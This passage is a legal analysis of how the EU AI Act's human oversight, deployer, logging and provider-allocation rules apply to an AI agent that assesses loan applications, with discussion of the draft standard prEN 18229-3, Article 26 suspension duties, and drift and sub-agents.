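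The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. AESIA is wary of retrospective review in high-risk uses, so the two documents may differ on this unless the draft restricts such review to cases where errors are easy to undo. Other clauses cover overload, identifying risk scenarios, and what belongs in the instructions for use and the technical documentation. The DIN list ends with an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements.

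In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the public could not see JTC 21's minutes or find out whose interests its members represent, and that large technology companies dominated the work. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. Two days later she nonetheless asked the Commission to press for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

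### From draft to presumption of conformity

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members vote and comment on the draft. The committee then considers the comments and revises the draft, and the members vote on the revised text in a second ballot, called the Formal Vote.

In October 2025 the two bodies shortened this route because the AI standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see each one before it went to enquiry. If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish without a Formal Vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

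The announcement doesn't name the six drafts, but the fast route applies to the standards the Commission requested, so it should be open to prEN 18229-3. If the draft takes that route, its first edition could keep weaknesses that reviewers pointed out during the enquiry. For example, if a national member objected that the safe-state clause was too vague, providers might have to work with that clause until a revision appeared.

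The enquiry on prEN 18229-3 has closed, but no result appears to be public yet, and the document remains a draft. The main legal effect of a harmonised standard is that providers who comply with it get a **presumption of conformity** with the requirements it covers. This applies only once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, so publishing the standard is not enough. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the system does not comply. The Commission reviews each published standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the Act.

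The Commission has moved some of that checking to an earlier stage. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), officials said that the requested standards would be assessed for eligibility before the public enquiry. That should make a late rejection less likely.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is so far the best guide to the timetable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the standard's enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 without the required level of approval. It therefore did not qualify for the fast route. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue record for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC announced publication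 on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the citation followed on 14 October.

That took about eight and a half months from the end of the enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18229-3 would reach the Official Journal around June 2027, some five months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single precedent. A positive enquiry vote could shorten the wait, and a critical Commission review could lengthen it.

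Using the standard will be voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with Article 14 in other ways. But a firm that wants to sell a lending agent in early 2028 has to decide well before then whether its orchestration layer can hold letters and report unfinished steps. It may have to base that decision on the text of the Act and a draft standard that could still change.

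## What the deployer must do

The lending agent's stop control is useful only if someone at the bank is watching the agent and has permission to stop it. Article 26 covers these duties of the deployer. The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy matches the older version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page word for word.

Five of the article's twelve paragraphs contain the general oversight duties. They cover following the instructions, assigning overseers, organising the work, monitoring and suspending use, and keeping logs. The Commission planned guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. None appear to be public yet, so deployers have to rely mostly on the article's wording.

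### Following the instructions

Under Article 26(1), a deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions for use. For example, if the instructions require a bank officer to read each file before releasing a refusal letter, the bank must arrange the work so that officers do so. A line in the staff handbook is probably not enough if officers routinely release fifty letters with one click.

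Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. The bank can use branch staff or a central team and set the shifts, but it must have someone read the files.

The instructions may require more oversight than the bank has staff for. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, 400 refusals a day take 40 hours to read, which is full-time work for five officers. The bank can assign five officers or give the agent fewer applications. Reading only every tenth file would breach Article 26(1) unless the software firm changed the instructions, even though it might be sensible risk management.

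Some instructions can't be followed however many staff the bank assigns. They might, for example, require one person to monitor every tool call live while the agent works on fifty files at once. The software firm has then arguably breached Article 14(3) by assigning the bank a measure that no deployer could carry out. But Article 26 contains no exception for impossible instructions, so the bank remains bound by them even if the firm is in breach. The bank has to get the instructions changed or do without the agent, and it is much better off finding this out before it signs the contract.

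Overloaded overseers may also hand their work to AI. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, mentions a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Loan officers with too many files could do the same. Article 26(2) requires the overseers to be natural persons, so the bank may use software to flag doubtful files, but not to do the reading that the instructions assign to a person.

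### The authority to stop

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but doesn't define these terms. A competent loan officer knows enough about lending and the agent's limits to recognise when the agent has wrongly refused a loan. Support would include enough time, and colleagues who can take over the files when the agent stops. In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to stop enforcing unspecified AI-literacy obligations on companies but keep the training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 26(2) remained unchanged.

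Authority is the hardest requirement to meet when the process makes money. Suppose an officer notices at ten in the morning that the refusal rate has doubled, but she needs the head of lending's approval to stop the agent, and the head of lending is in a meeting until noon. Article 14(4)(e) lists interrupting the system among the things overseers must be able to do, so she lacks authority that is necessary under Article 26(2). The bank could make the head of lending the overseer instead, but that person would then have to monitor the agent.

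The bank can easily give the officer formal authority to stop the agent, through written permission to act on her own judgement and a user account that includes the stop control. How the bank treats her after a stop matters at least as much. If her bonus depends on how many files she closes, every stop costs her money. McClune argues in an opinion piece that the person the Act relies on to override a system is the one who gets penalised. The piece gives no figures on how often this happens, but the incentive is clear. Article 26 does not expressly protect an overseer from a bad appraisal for stopping a profitable process. Still, a bank that punished reasonable stops would struggle to show that it had given its overseers either authority or support.

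The bank could let any officer stop the agent but allow only a manager to restart it, because repeating a fault through a mistaken restart is worse than delaying some applications through an unnecessary stop. Alternatively, it could let the officers who read files hold back letters, and give the stop control to a duty lead. Someone authorised to use that control must then be available whenever the agent is running, including overnight, because Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system throughout its use.

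The overseer does not have to be an employee. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They may be very competent, but contractors are in a weak position to halt a client's business, so the bank would have to state explicitly that they have the power to do so.

### How many overseers

Article 26 does not specify how many people must oversee a system. The Act sets a minimum only in Article 14(5), for **remote biometric identification**, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a stadium might compare faces at the gate with a list of banned visitors, if data protection law allows it. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified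 and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that the second person must examine the match itself, not just the first person's answer. Under Article 12(3), the system's logs must identify the people who checked the match.

Article 14(5) formally applies to the oversight measures the provider identifies, but the deployer has to find the two people it requires. The two-person rule covers acting on the system's output, so one person can still stop the system. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because a false match in those areas can lead to someone losing their freedom.

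For the lending agent, the right number depends on the volume of applications and the hours the agent runs. Article 27 at least requires the bank to write down its plan. Before first use, deployers of credit-scoring systems (and some other deployers, including public bodies) must assess the impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures according to the instructions, how often it intends to use the system, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance arrangements.

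The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not require the bank to state the number of overseers, but an authority that compares the planned volume with the planned oversight could spot a shortage of overseers before the agent affects any applicant. How much detail the authority gets will depend partly on the questionnaire. According to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

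### The duty to suspend use

Article 14 makes a stop possible. Article 26(5) makes one compulsory in certain circumstances, and so amounts to a second stop duty.

The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

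| | Stop control, Article 14(4)(e) | Suspension, Article 26(5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | The provider makes a stop possible | The deployer stops using the system |
| **Who decides** | The overseer | The deployer as an organisation |
| **Trigger** | The overseer's judgement | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk |
| **Scope** | One operation or the whole system | The deployer's use of the system |
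| **Manner** | A halt in a safe state | Not specified |
| **What follows** | No notice required | Notice to the provider or distributor and to the authority |

"Risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Article 79(1) uses the definition in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, limited to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In substance, the system must have the potential to cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and foreseeable use. An ordinary error rate in a credit-scoring system, for example, does not require suspension.

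The deployer does not need much evidence, though, only "reason to consider" that the system "may" present such a risk. The bank can use the instructions as a baseline, because Article 13(3) requires them to state the expected accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. If the agent is far less accurate than stated, the bank has reason to consider that it may present such a risk.

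An overseer's stop and a suspension can each happen without the other. An officer might stop the agent because the credit register is down for maintenance and restart it an hour later, with no need for a suspension. Or the bank's monthly figures might show that the agent refuses people returning from parental leave far more often than other applicants with the same income. The bank must then suspend use, even if the agent isn't running at the time.

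The duty falls on the bank, but a loan officer will often be the first to see signs of a problem. The bank therefore needs a quick way for officers to reach someone who can decide whether to suspend use of the agent. Otherwise officers may stop and restart it every few days without anyone asking why.

The duty to suspend and notify covers only risks from using the system according to its instructions. If officers caused the problem by ignoring the instructions, the bank must correct its own practice under Article 26(1), but the Act does not expressly require it to suspend use or notify anyone. This gives a deployer some reason to blame its staff for a fault in the system. If the bank repeatedly attributes problems to "user error" by trained officers, it should doubt that explanation.

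The **timing** of a suspension is less clear than it should be. Grammatically, "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform, and the duty to suspend has no time limit of its own. Article 26(10) is stricter about police use of remote biometric identification after the event, for example on recorded footage. If a judge or authority refuses authorisation, the police must stop the use linked to that request "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to that use. The bank could cite this difference to justify a short, orderly shutdown, which would also avoid leaving refusals half-processed, but it could hardly justify running the agent for another two weeks while its lawyers draft the notice.

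Article 26(5) does not mention a safe state either, or specify how to suspend use. The bank can stop giving the agent new applications, or it can use the stop control and leave the agent off. If the agent is working when the bank decides to suspend use, the stop control is safer than cutting off the agent's access.

The bank must suspend use of "that system", which read literally means the whole agent. If the fault seems to affect only self-employed applicants, the bank might argue that it can keep using the agent for everyone else because that use presents no risk. This argument is weak while nobody knows the cause, but much stronger once the software firm has found it and confirmed that the fault does not affect other applicants.

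A suspension at one bank can also protect applicants at other banks that use the same agent and may not have noticed the fault. Once the software firm knows of the risk, Article 20(2) requires it to investigate the causes immediately, together with the bank that reported the risk, and to inform the authorities. If the firm has reason to think that the agent does not comply with the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent and, where applicable, inform the other deployers.

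Article 26 does not state when the bank may resume using the agent. The natural reading is that it may do so once it no longer has reason to consider that the agent presents a risk. The bank will usually need an explanation or a repair from the software firm first, because a lack of incidents while the agent is switched off does not show that the risk is gone.

If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73's rules on provider incident reports apply to the bank, adapted as necessary. A serious incident includes a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory refusals could qualify. Such an incident will nearly always give the bank reason to suspend use of the system as well, although the sentence on incidents does not itself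 require this.

### When the instructions are silent on stopping

If the software firm's instructions explain how to read the score and how to release letters but not how to stop the agent, the firm has probably breached Article 13(3)(d). The bank still needs an overseer with authority to stop the agent, and it must still suspend use if the agent may present a risk.

Before first use, the bank should ask the firm how to stop the agent and what happens to queued letters and open files when it stops. The bank can also prepare its own fallback, such as revoking the agent's access to the bank's records. Article 26(3) mentions only the measures the provider has indicated, but nothing in Article 26 forbids additional ones. The bank would need to try the fallback on test applications first.

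If the firm cannot name any way to stop the agent, the agent almost certainly fails Article 14, which is a bigger problem than the missing paragraph. The bank would then have reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, so it should not start using it. But the bank might not discover this in time. Importers and distributors must check the CE marking and accompanying documents before they pass on a high-risk system, but Article 26 gives deployers no general duty of that kind.

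Instructions can also discourage stopping, for example with a warning never to interrupt a batch. The bank should take the warning seriously, since there may be a technical reason for it, and the safest way to halt may be to let the current step finish. But the bank must still comply with Article 26(5) even when it follows the instructions, so it cannot let a faulty two-day batch run to the end.

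### The special monitoring rule for banks

Article 26(5) has a special rule for financial institutions that must meet internal governance requirements under EU financial services law. They fulfil "the monitoring obligation set out in the first subparagraph" by complying with those requirements. The bank in the lending example therefore does not need a separate monitoring system for the AI Act. A lender not subject to those requirements has the ordinary monitoring duty.

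The narrow reading of the special rule, on which it replaces only the duty to monitor, is better, although the rule's scope is not obvious. The first subparagraph also contains duties to inform and to suspend, and on a broad reading a bank with sound internal governance would have satisfied those too. The narrow reading fits the words "monitoring obligation". It also fits Article 17(4), which gives banks that are providers a similar concession on quality management but expressly leaves their procedures for reporting serious incidents in place. It would be odd to require incident reporting from a bank that builds a scoring system but not from a bank that buys one.

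On the narrow reading, the bank must still follow the instructions, assign overseers, suspend use and send the notices. Under Article 74(6), the authority it notifies will normally be its national financial supervisor.

Financial regulators may put less weight on individual overseers than the Act does. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Neither institution enforces the AI Act. Even if EU supervisors took a similar view, a bank with clear lines of responsibility up to its board could still breach Article 26(2) if nobody at the loan desk had the authority to stop the agent.

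Banking rules on internal governance also differ in purpose, since they exist largely to keep banks sound, and a bank can refuse many creditworthy people without endangering itself. Monitoring focused mainly on bad loans would miss wrongful refusals, the main danger to applicants. The bank will have to add checks for wrongful refusals to its existing risk controls to know when Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use of the system.

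### Logs that the platform company holds

Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The bank keeps them as part of its records under financial services law. Six months may be too short for lending if applicants can challenge a refusal after that.

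The deployer's duty to keep logs applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. In the lending example, the orchestration layer may write its record of tool calls to the platform company's servers. The platform company is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so neither article applies to it. If neither the software firm nor the bank controls the logs, the platform company could delete them after thirty days without a breach of either article.

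The Act does not define control. It could mean only running the storage, or it could also include a contractual right to obtain copies or prevent deletion. The wider meaning fits the purpose of the logs better, because Article 12 requires them to support the deployer's monitoring and help identify situations where the system may present a risk. But even under the wider meaning, a bank with no right to the logs does not control them.

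The bank must still meet its other duties despite that gap. Its duty to monitor extends beyond the logs it controls, and it needs the tool-call record to find faults and, after a stop, to see which letters went out.

Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The simplest solution is for the bank to insist, before it starts using the agent, that the logs be continuously copied to its own storage. The software firm can promise this only if its agreement with the platform company allows it.

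## Who counts as the provider of an agent built from other companies' parts

The software firm has to build the lending agent's stop control because it is the provider. But if the bank renames the agent, builds its own or connects a new tool to it, that duty can pass to the bank, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

Real agents can have more contributors than this one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists a base model, an orchestration framework, plugins, retrieval infrastructure, user-specific memory and sub-agents, which may come from different parties.

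### Why the model company is normally not the provider

In its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains such a model and has some form of interface, which makes the whole a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

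The Omnibus did not change this, although *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the amended Act as treating agentic systems as distinct enough that assessing them requires separate competence.

The two sets of rules usually apply to different companies. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out that under the Act's definitions a company can place a model on the market, but only a system can be put into service or have a deployer. They describe a model as a mathematical function learned from data. Connecting it to tools or a document search leaves that function unchanged, so these additions belong to the system. The model company is therefore the provider of the model under Chapter V, and the software firm that builds the agent around it is the provider of the system.

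*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model company that sells a finished agent under its own name has both sets of duties. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model rarely takes on the model provider's duties. Under the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A software firm that fine-tunes a large model on old loan files would normally use far less than that.

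If the platform company sells orchestration software that customers must combine with a model and tools, it supplies a part. If it sells a working agent that can do many kinds of task, it is the provider of a general-purpose AI system, though not necessarily of a high-risk one. Nannini and colleagues think such a company has two sensible options. It can exclude uses such as credit and employment, both in its contracts and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that its customers' foreseeable uses would trigger.

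### Three ways to become the provider

A company that assembles a new agent and sells it or starts using it under its own name is the provider under Article 3. Article 25(1) deals with systems that are already on the market or in service. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

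- (a) puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- (b) makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The earlier provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", but it usually has to help the new provider. If one of the software firm's forty bank customers becomes the provider of its own copy, the firm presumably remains the provider for the other thirty-nine.

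Route (c) is puzzling because Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the *provider* intends, which a customer cannot change. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the customer's own purpose counts in this situation, which works well for the uses listed in Annex III.

Route (c) works less well for products under Annex I. The Court of Justice has held, under the older medical devices directive, that the manufacturer's intention decides whether software is a medical device. Under that test, a clinic that used a general assistant for diagnosis would never trigger route (c). Hacker and Holweg therefore argue that Article 25 should override the product rules on this point. They accept the odd result that the assistant could be a high-risk AI system without being a medical device.

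### The lending agent in six variants

| What happens | Provider | Deployer | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank buys the finished agent | Software firm | Bank | Clear |
| The bank puts its own name on the agent | Bank | Bank | Fairly clear, unless the contract leaves the duties with the firm |
| The bank builds its own agent on the platform | Bank | Bank | Clear if the platform company supplies only parts |
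| The bank points a general assistant at loan files | Bank, or the assistant's vendor if it never excluded such uses | Bank | Disputed |
| The bank adds a tool that sends decisions to applicants | Bank, unless the firm's assessment covered this | Bank | Fairly clear |
| The software firm swaps the underlying model | Software firm | Bank | Clear, but the firm may need a new conformity assessment |

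A bank that **buys the finished agent** can still become its provider by changing the settings. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants. Its HR department uses the vendor's configuration screen to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. This may change the system's risks even though the code stays the same. If the bank moves the lending agent's cut-off within a range that the software firm tested, the firm has foreseen the change and remains the provider. The firm can avoid disputes by documenting that range and blocking values outside it.

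Rebranding makes the bank the provider under route (a), even if only its own loan officers see the new name, because the text has no exception for internal use. The uncertainty arises because only this route applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated".

A contract may be able to keep the software firm responsible to the authorities, as the words "obligations are otherwise allocated" suggest. Or it may settle only which company does the work and pays for it, leaving the bank responsible to the authorities. Article 25(2) supports the second reading, because the earlier provider stops being the provider whenever route (a) applies, and the article does not mention contracts. If a contract also released the bank, the system would have no provider. A bank that wants its logo on the screen should therefore have the contract state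 that the firm keeps the provider's duties, but should not rely on that clause alone.

A bank that builds its own agent is the provider under Article 3, so none of the three routes is needed. If the platform already offered a working general agent and the bank only gave it instructions and tools for lending, the bank becomes the provider through route (c).

If the platform company instead offers a ready-made "loan assessment" template, it has itself specified a high-risk purpose and may well be the provider of that template. The bank would then be the deployer, as long as it uses the template unchanged.

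### The general assistant and the Commission's draft guidelines

Suppose the bank has licensed an AI office assistant for all its staff, and the head of lending tells loan officers to have it assess every loan application and recommend approval or refusal. The sources give three different answers about who the provider is.

Hacker and Holweg consider the bank the provider. They reason that being capable of a high-risk use does not make a system high-risk, so the assistant was not high-risk when the vendor sold it and became so only when the bank gave it a high-risk purpose. They add that route (c) expressly mentions general-purpose AI systems, which would be pointless if every such system were high-risk from the start.

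*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, reaches the opposite conclusion about an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. The paper places the provider's obligations on the company that provides the agent.

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, who counts as the provider depends on how the vendor describes its product. An assistant advertised for any task is already high-risk, so the vendor is its provider. If the vendor has clearly excluded lending, the bank becomes the provider through route (c).

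Route (c) would still cover assistants whose vendors have excluded high-risk uses, so Hacker and Holweg's argument about a pointless rule does not defeat the draft. Article 25(2) is harder to reconcile with the draft. It releases the earlier provider from helping the new one if the earlier provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. For this exception to have a use, route (c) must also cover some systems whose providers did not specify this. On the draft's reading, a broadly advertised assistant could never be one of them, but a parcel-tracking system could. The exception would therefore still have a use, and the text does not settle the dispute.

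Route (c) is also unclear because it covers systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", which could include an assistant that the vendor should have classified as high-risk but didn't. The bank would then be the provider even though the vendor broke the rules first. Until a court decides, a bank that wants an assistant to assess applicants should plan on being the provider.

Staff may also gradually start using an assistant in lending. Schnurr describes a similar case in hiring, where HR employees rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills. He finds it unclear whether this triggers route (c), and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

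The draft guidelines contain a test that could help, although the European Commission wrote it for the exemption in Article 6(3). A system's task can be preparatory if its output is general supplementary information, but not if it is a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. By that test, asking the assistant to explain a lending rule would not be a high-risk use, but asking it whether an applicant can afford the loan would be. If a single officer asks the assistant to assess applicants against the bank's policy, the bank has hardly changed the system's purpose, but it probably has if managers know of the practice and tolerate it.

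A provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to take part, even if that person is in charge of the decision. Under the draft, the type and degree of human involvement matter only as evidence that the system's task falls under the exemption, for example because it is narrow or preparatory.

Modules that jointly influence a decision count as one system, so a module can be exempt only if it is separable and its task is narrow. In the draft's border control example, a tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt unless it also marks some of them as "less useful".

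According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the European Commission extended the consultation on the guidelines to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to be public yet. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain the three routes in more detail.

### When a change is substantial

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment, because a broader one covers more later changes. But the provider must assess the changes it includes, and reserving the right to "add further tools" does not show that the agent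 would still comply once they are added.

In the version that the software firm assessed, a loan officer releases every refusal letter. Suppose the bank's IT department now connects the bank's mail service, so that the agent sends decisions to applicants itself. This removes a check the firm relied on under Article 14 and may leave the stop control unable to stop letters. Because the change has these effects and the firm did not plan for it, the bank has made a substantial modification and becomes the provider under route (b). Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes both external tools and altered oversight arrangements.

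If the firm tested automatic sending and documented it as an option, however, the bank is only using the agent as planned. Adding a mail tool that sends a letter only after an officer has released it changes the agent much less and may not be a substantial modification. If the firm adds automatic sending in an update, it remains the provider and needs a new conformity assessment.

IT staff may regard the mail service as a routine integration. Schnurr observes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The bank and the software firm could then both keep assuming that the firm is the provider, while nobody has assessed the agent actually in use.

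The software firm remains the provider when it **swaps the underlying model**, but it may have to repeat the conformity assessment. Schnurr discusses a vendor that replaces the model in a recruitment system and significantly changes its accuracy. In his view, the need for a new assessment depends largely on whether the initial one anticipated the update. Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes from a new assessment in systems that continue to learn after release, but a replacement model is not the result of the old one's learning. The firm has a stronger case for not repeating the assessment if the initial one specified which tests a new model must pass, including tests of refusal rates for different groups and of the stop control.

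The model company might also update the model behind the same interface without telling the software firm. A literal reading of Article 25(1) could make the model company an "other third-party" that has modified every high-risk system built on its model. That would be strange, since the model company may not know those systems exist. The better view is that the model company has changed its own product, and the software firm remains responsible for the model it built into its system. If it can, the software firm should get a contract that fixes the model version.

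Changes to one system can have similar effects on another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update improves the first system and stays within its change plan, but the second now receives scores outside the range on which it was validated. If the credit register recalibrated its scores, the lending agent could have the same problem even though nobody had modified it.

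### CERRE's proposals

Schnurr's paper makes six recommendations for the guidance that the Commission's AI Office is preparing:

1. Set workable criteria for when a change affects compliance, supported by a typology of changes and by lists of examples on either side of the line.
2. Clarify how large a change of purpose must be, especially within a single use listed in Annex III.
3. Explain how the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems, which have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.
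4. Mark the boundary between testing, internal use and placing on the market.
5. Specify what companies along the supply chain must tell each other and how they must cooperate.
6. Align shared terms with other EU product laws and keep national enforcement consistent.

The criteria in the first recommendation are new functions that create or increase risks, and significant changes in performance or in qualities such as bias and robustness. Schnurr draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which treats a modified product as new if, among other things, the kind of hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The AI Act's definition requires only that compliance be "affected", which could include an improvement. If guidance focused on new or increased risk, providers would not need a fresh assessment each time they made an agent more accurate.

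Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, but suggests that a periodic check could determine whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such a check would suit agents particularly well. If the software firm adjusts the lending agent's instructions every week, each edit may be minor, but after a year the agent could treat self-employed applicants quite differently. Schnurr acknowledges that the check would add to the compliance burden.

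The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own. A high threshold would benefit companies that update software often. The backstop, which would work against that interest, is the part most worth keeping.

### Behaviour that drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has updated it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

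- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses tools from a documented list or looks up documents as it works. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this, it is not a substantial modification.
- **Continuous learning.** The agent updates its model on data from actual use. This may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and assessed it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent combines its tools in ways the provider did not anticipate, or a memory carried over from earlier tasks gradually shifts what it does.

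They conclude that high-risk agents with *untraceable* drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. A provider must be able to show that its system still behaves within the limits it assessed. If the provider can't detect a departure from those limits, it can't know whether the system has been substantially modified. In their view, such a system also fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

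The statement that these requirements are "already binding" is wrong, because the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. The argument is better read as a prediction of what providers will have to show from then on.

It is sound on that reading, but much depends on what "untraceable" means. A provider that cannot tell when its agent has changed could hardly claim to be monitoring it. But the Act does not require a provider to explain every variation in an agent's behaviour. Article 15 requires an *appropriate* level of accuracy and robustness, which a provider can monitor through samples and repeated tests.

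Nannini and colleagues describe how to make drift traceable. The provider saves versions of the agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals, compares its behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment, and reassesses it when the difference passes a threshold. Suppose the lending agent keeps notes on past files. The software firm could run the same 500 test applications every week. If refusals rose from 150 to 210, it could restore older versions of the notes until it found the one that caused the rise. Without saved versions, it could not tell such a shift from the agent's random variation.

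Many providers can also avoid most of the problem by fixing the agent's model version and tool list and erasing its memory after each application, which leaves little that can drift. The objection is strongest for groups of agents that share a lasting memory. Nannini and colleagues report that validated methods for evaluating such groups hardly exist, so a provider might save every version and still not know what to measure.

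Drift does not normally change who the provider is. Route (b) requires a company to "make" a substantial modification, and a bank that uses the agent as instructed has made none. So the software firm remains responsible for an agent that drifts at the bank. This would change if the bank switched on a memory function that the firm had delivered switched off and never assessed.

An agent may take up a high-risk task that nobody gave it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents' risks often emerge in new contexts or with new abilities, and may have little to do with a predefined purpose. Suppose a bank tells an office agent to clear the backlog in a shared inbox, and the agent starts assessing the loan applications it finds there. Schnurr considers route (c) poorly suited to such cases, because no one has decided on the new purpose. If the vendor excluded lending, the bank is the more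 plausible provider, since it gave the agent the broad instruction and access to the inbox. But this requires a broad reading of what it means to modify a purpose, and the bank would do better to block the agent's access.

### Sub-agents created at run time

The lending agent's orchestration layer may start sub-agents, for example one for each bank statement. A sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds inside the software firm's product. It has no provider of its own, because nobody sells it or puts it into service separately. The draft guidelines support this view, since they treat linked agentic actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

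The firm therefore has to assess sub-agents that do not exist yet. It can't test each one, but it can set limits that apply to all of them, such as which tools they may call, how many may run at once and whether they may start others. A sub-agent that stays within tested limits is behaving as the firm foresaw. If sub-agents can write their own tools or obtain wider access rights, the firm will find it much harder to show what its assessment covered.

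Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes orchestration controlled by one provider from interactions between different companies' agents. Suppose the lending agent sends payslips to an income-checking agent run by another company. The income-checking agent has its own provider, but its output feeds the loan recommendation, so the draft guidelines would treat the combination as one high-risk system. They do not specify who provides the combination. The most natural candidate is the company that joined the two agents and put its name on the result, here the software firm. If the bank connected the agents instead, the case resembles that of the added mail tool.

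The lending agent might also find the income-checking agent in an online directory while running, in which case no company has chosen that partner. The firm still built an agent that could make the choice, so its assessment has to cover the possibility, although it cannot test a partner it does not know. Testing each agent alone would not be enough. Nugteren cites an experiment on the misuse of AI models in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. A cautious firm would let its agent contact only partners on an approved list.

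Nugteren also points out that the single-system rule covers configurations that jointly serve a listed purpose, but not harm that arises when separately controlled agents interact without such a purpose. According to Nugteren's summary, The Future Society's report *Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2025) argues that agents' autonomous action, tool use and coordination may justify updating Annex III. Such an update would make more agents high-risk, but it would not change the rules on who counts as their provider.

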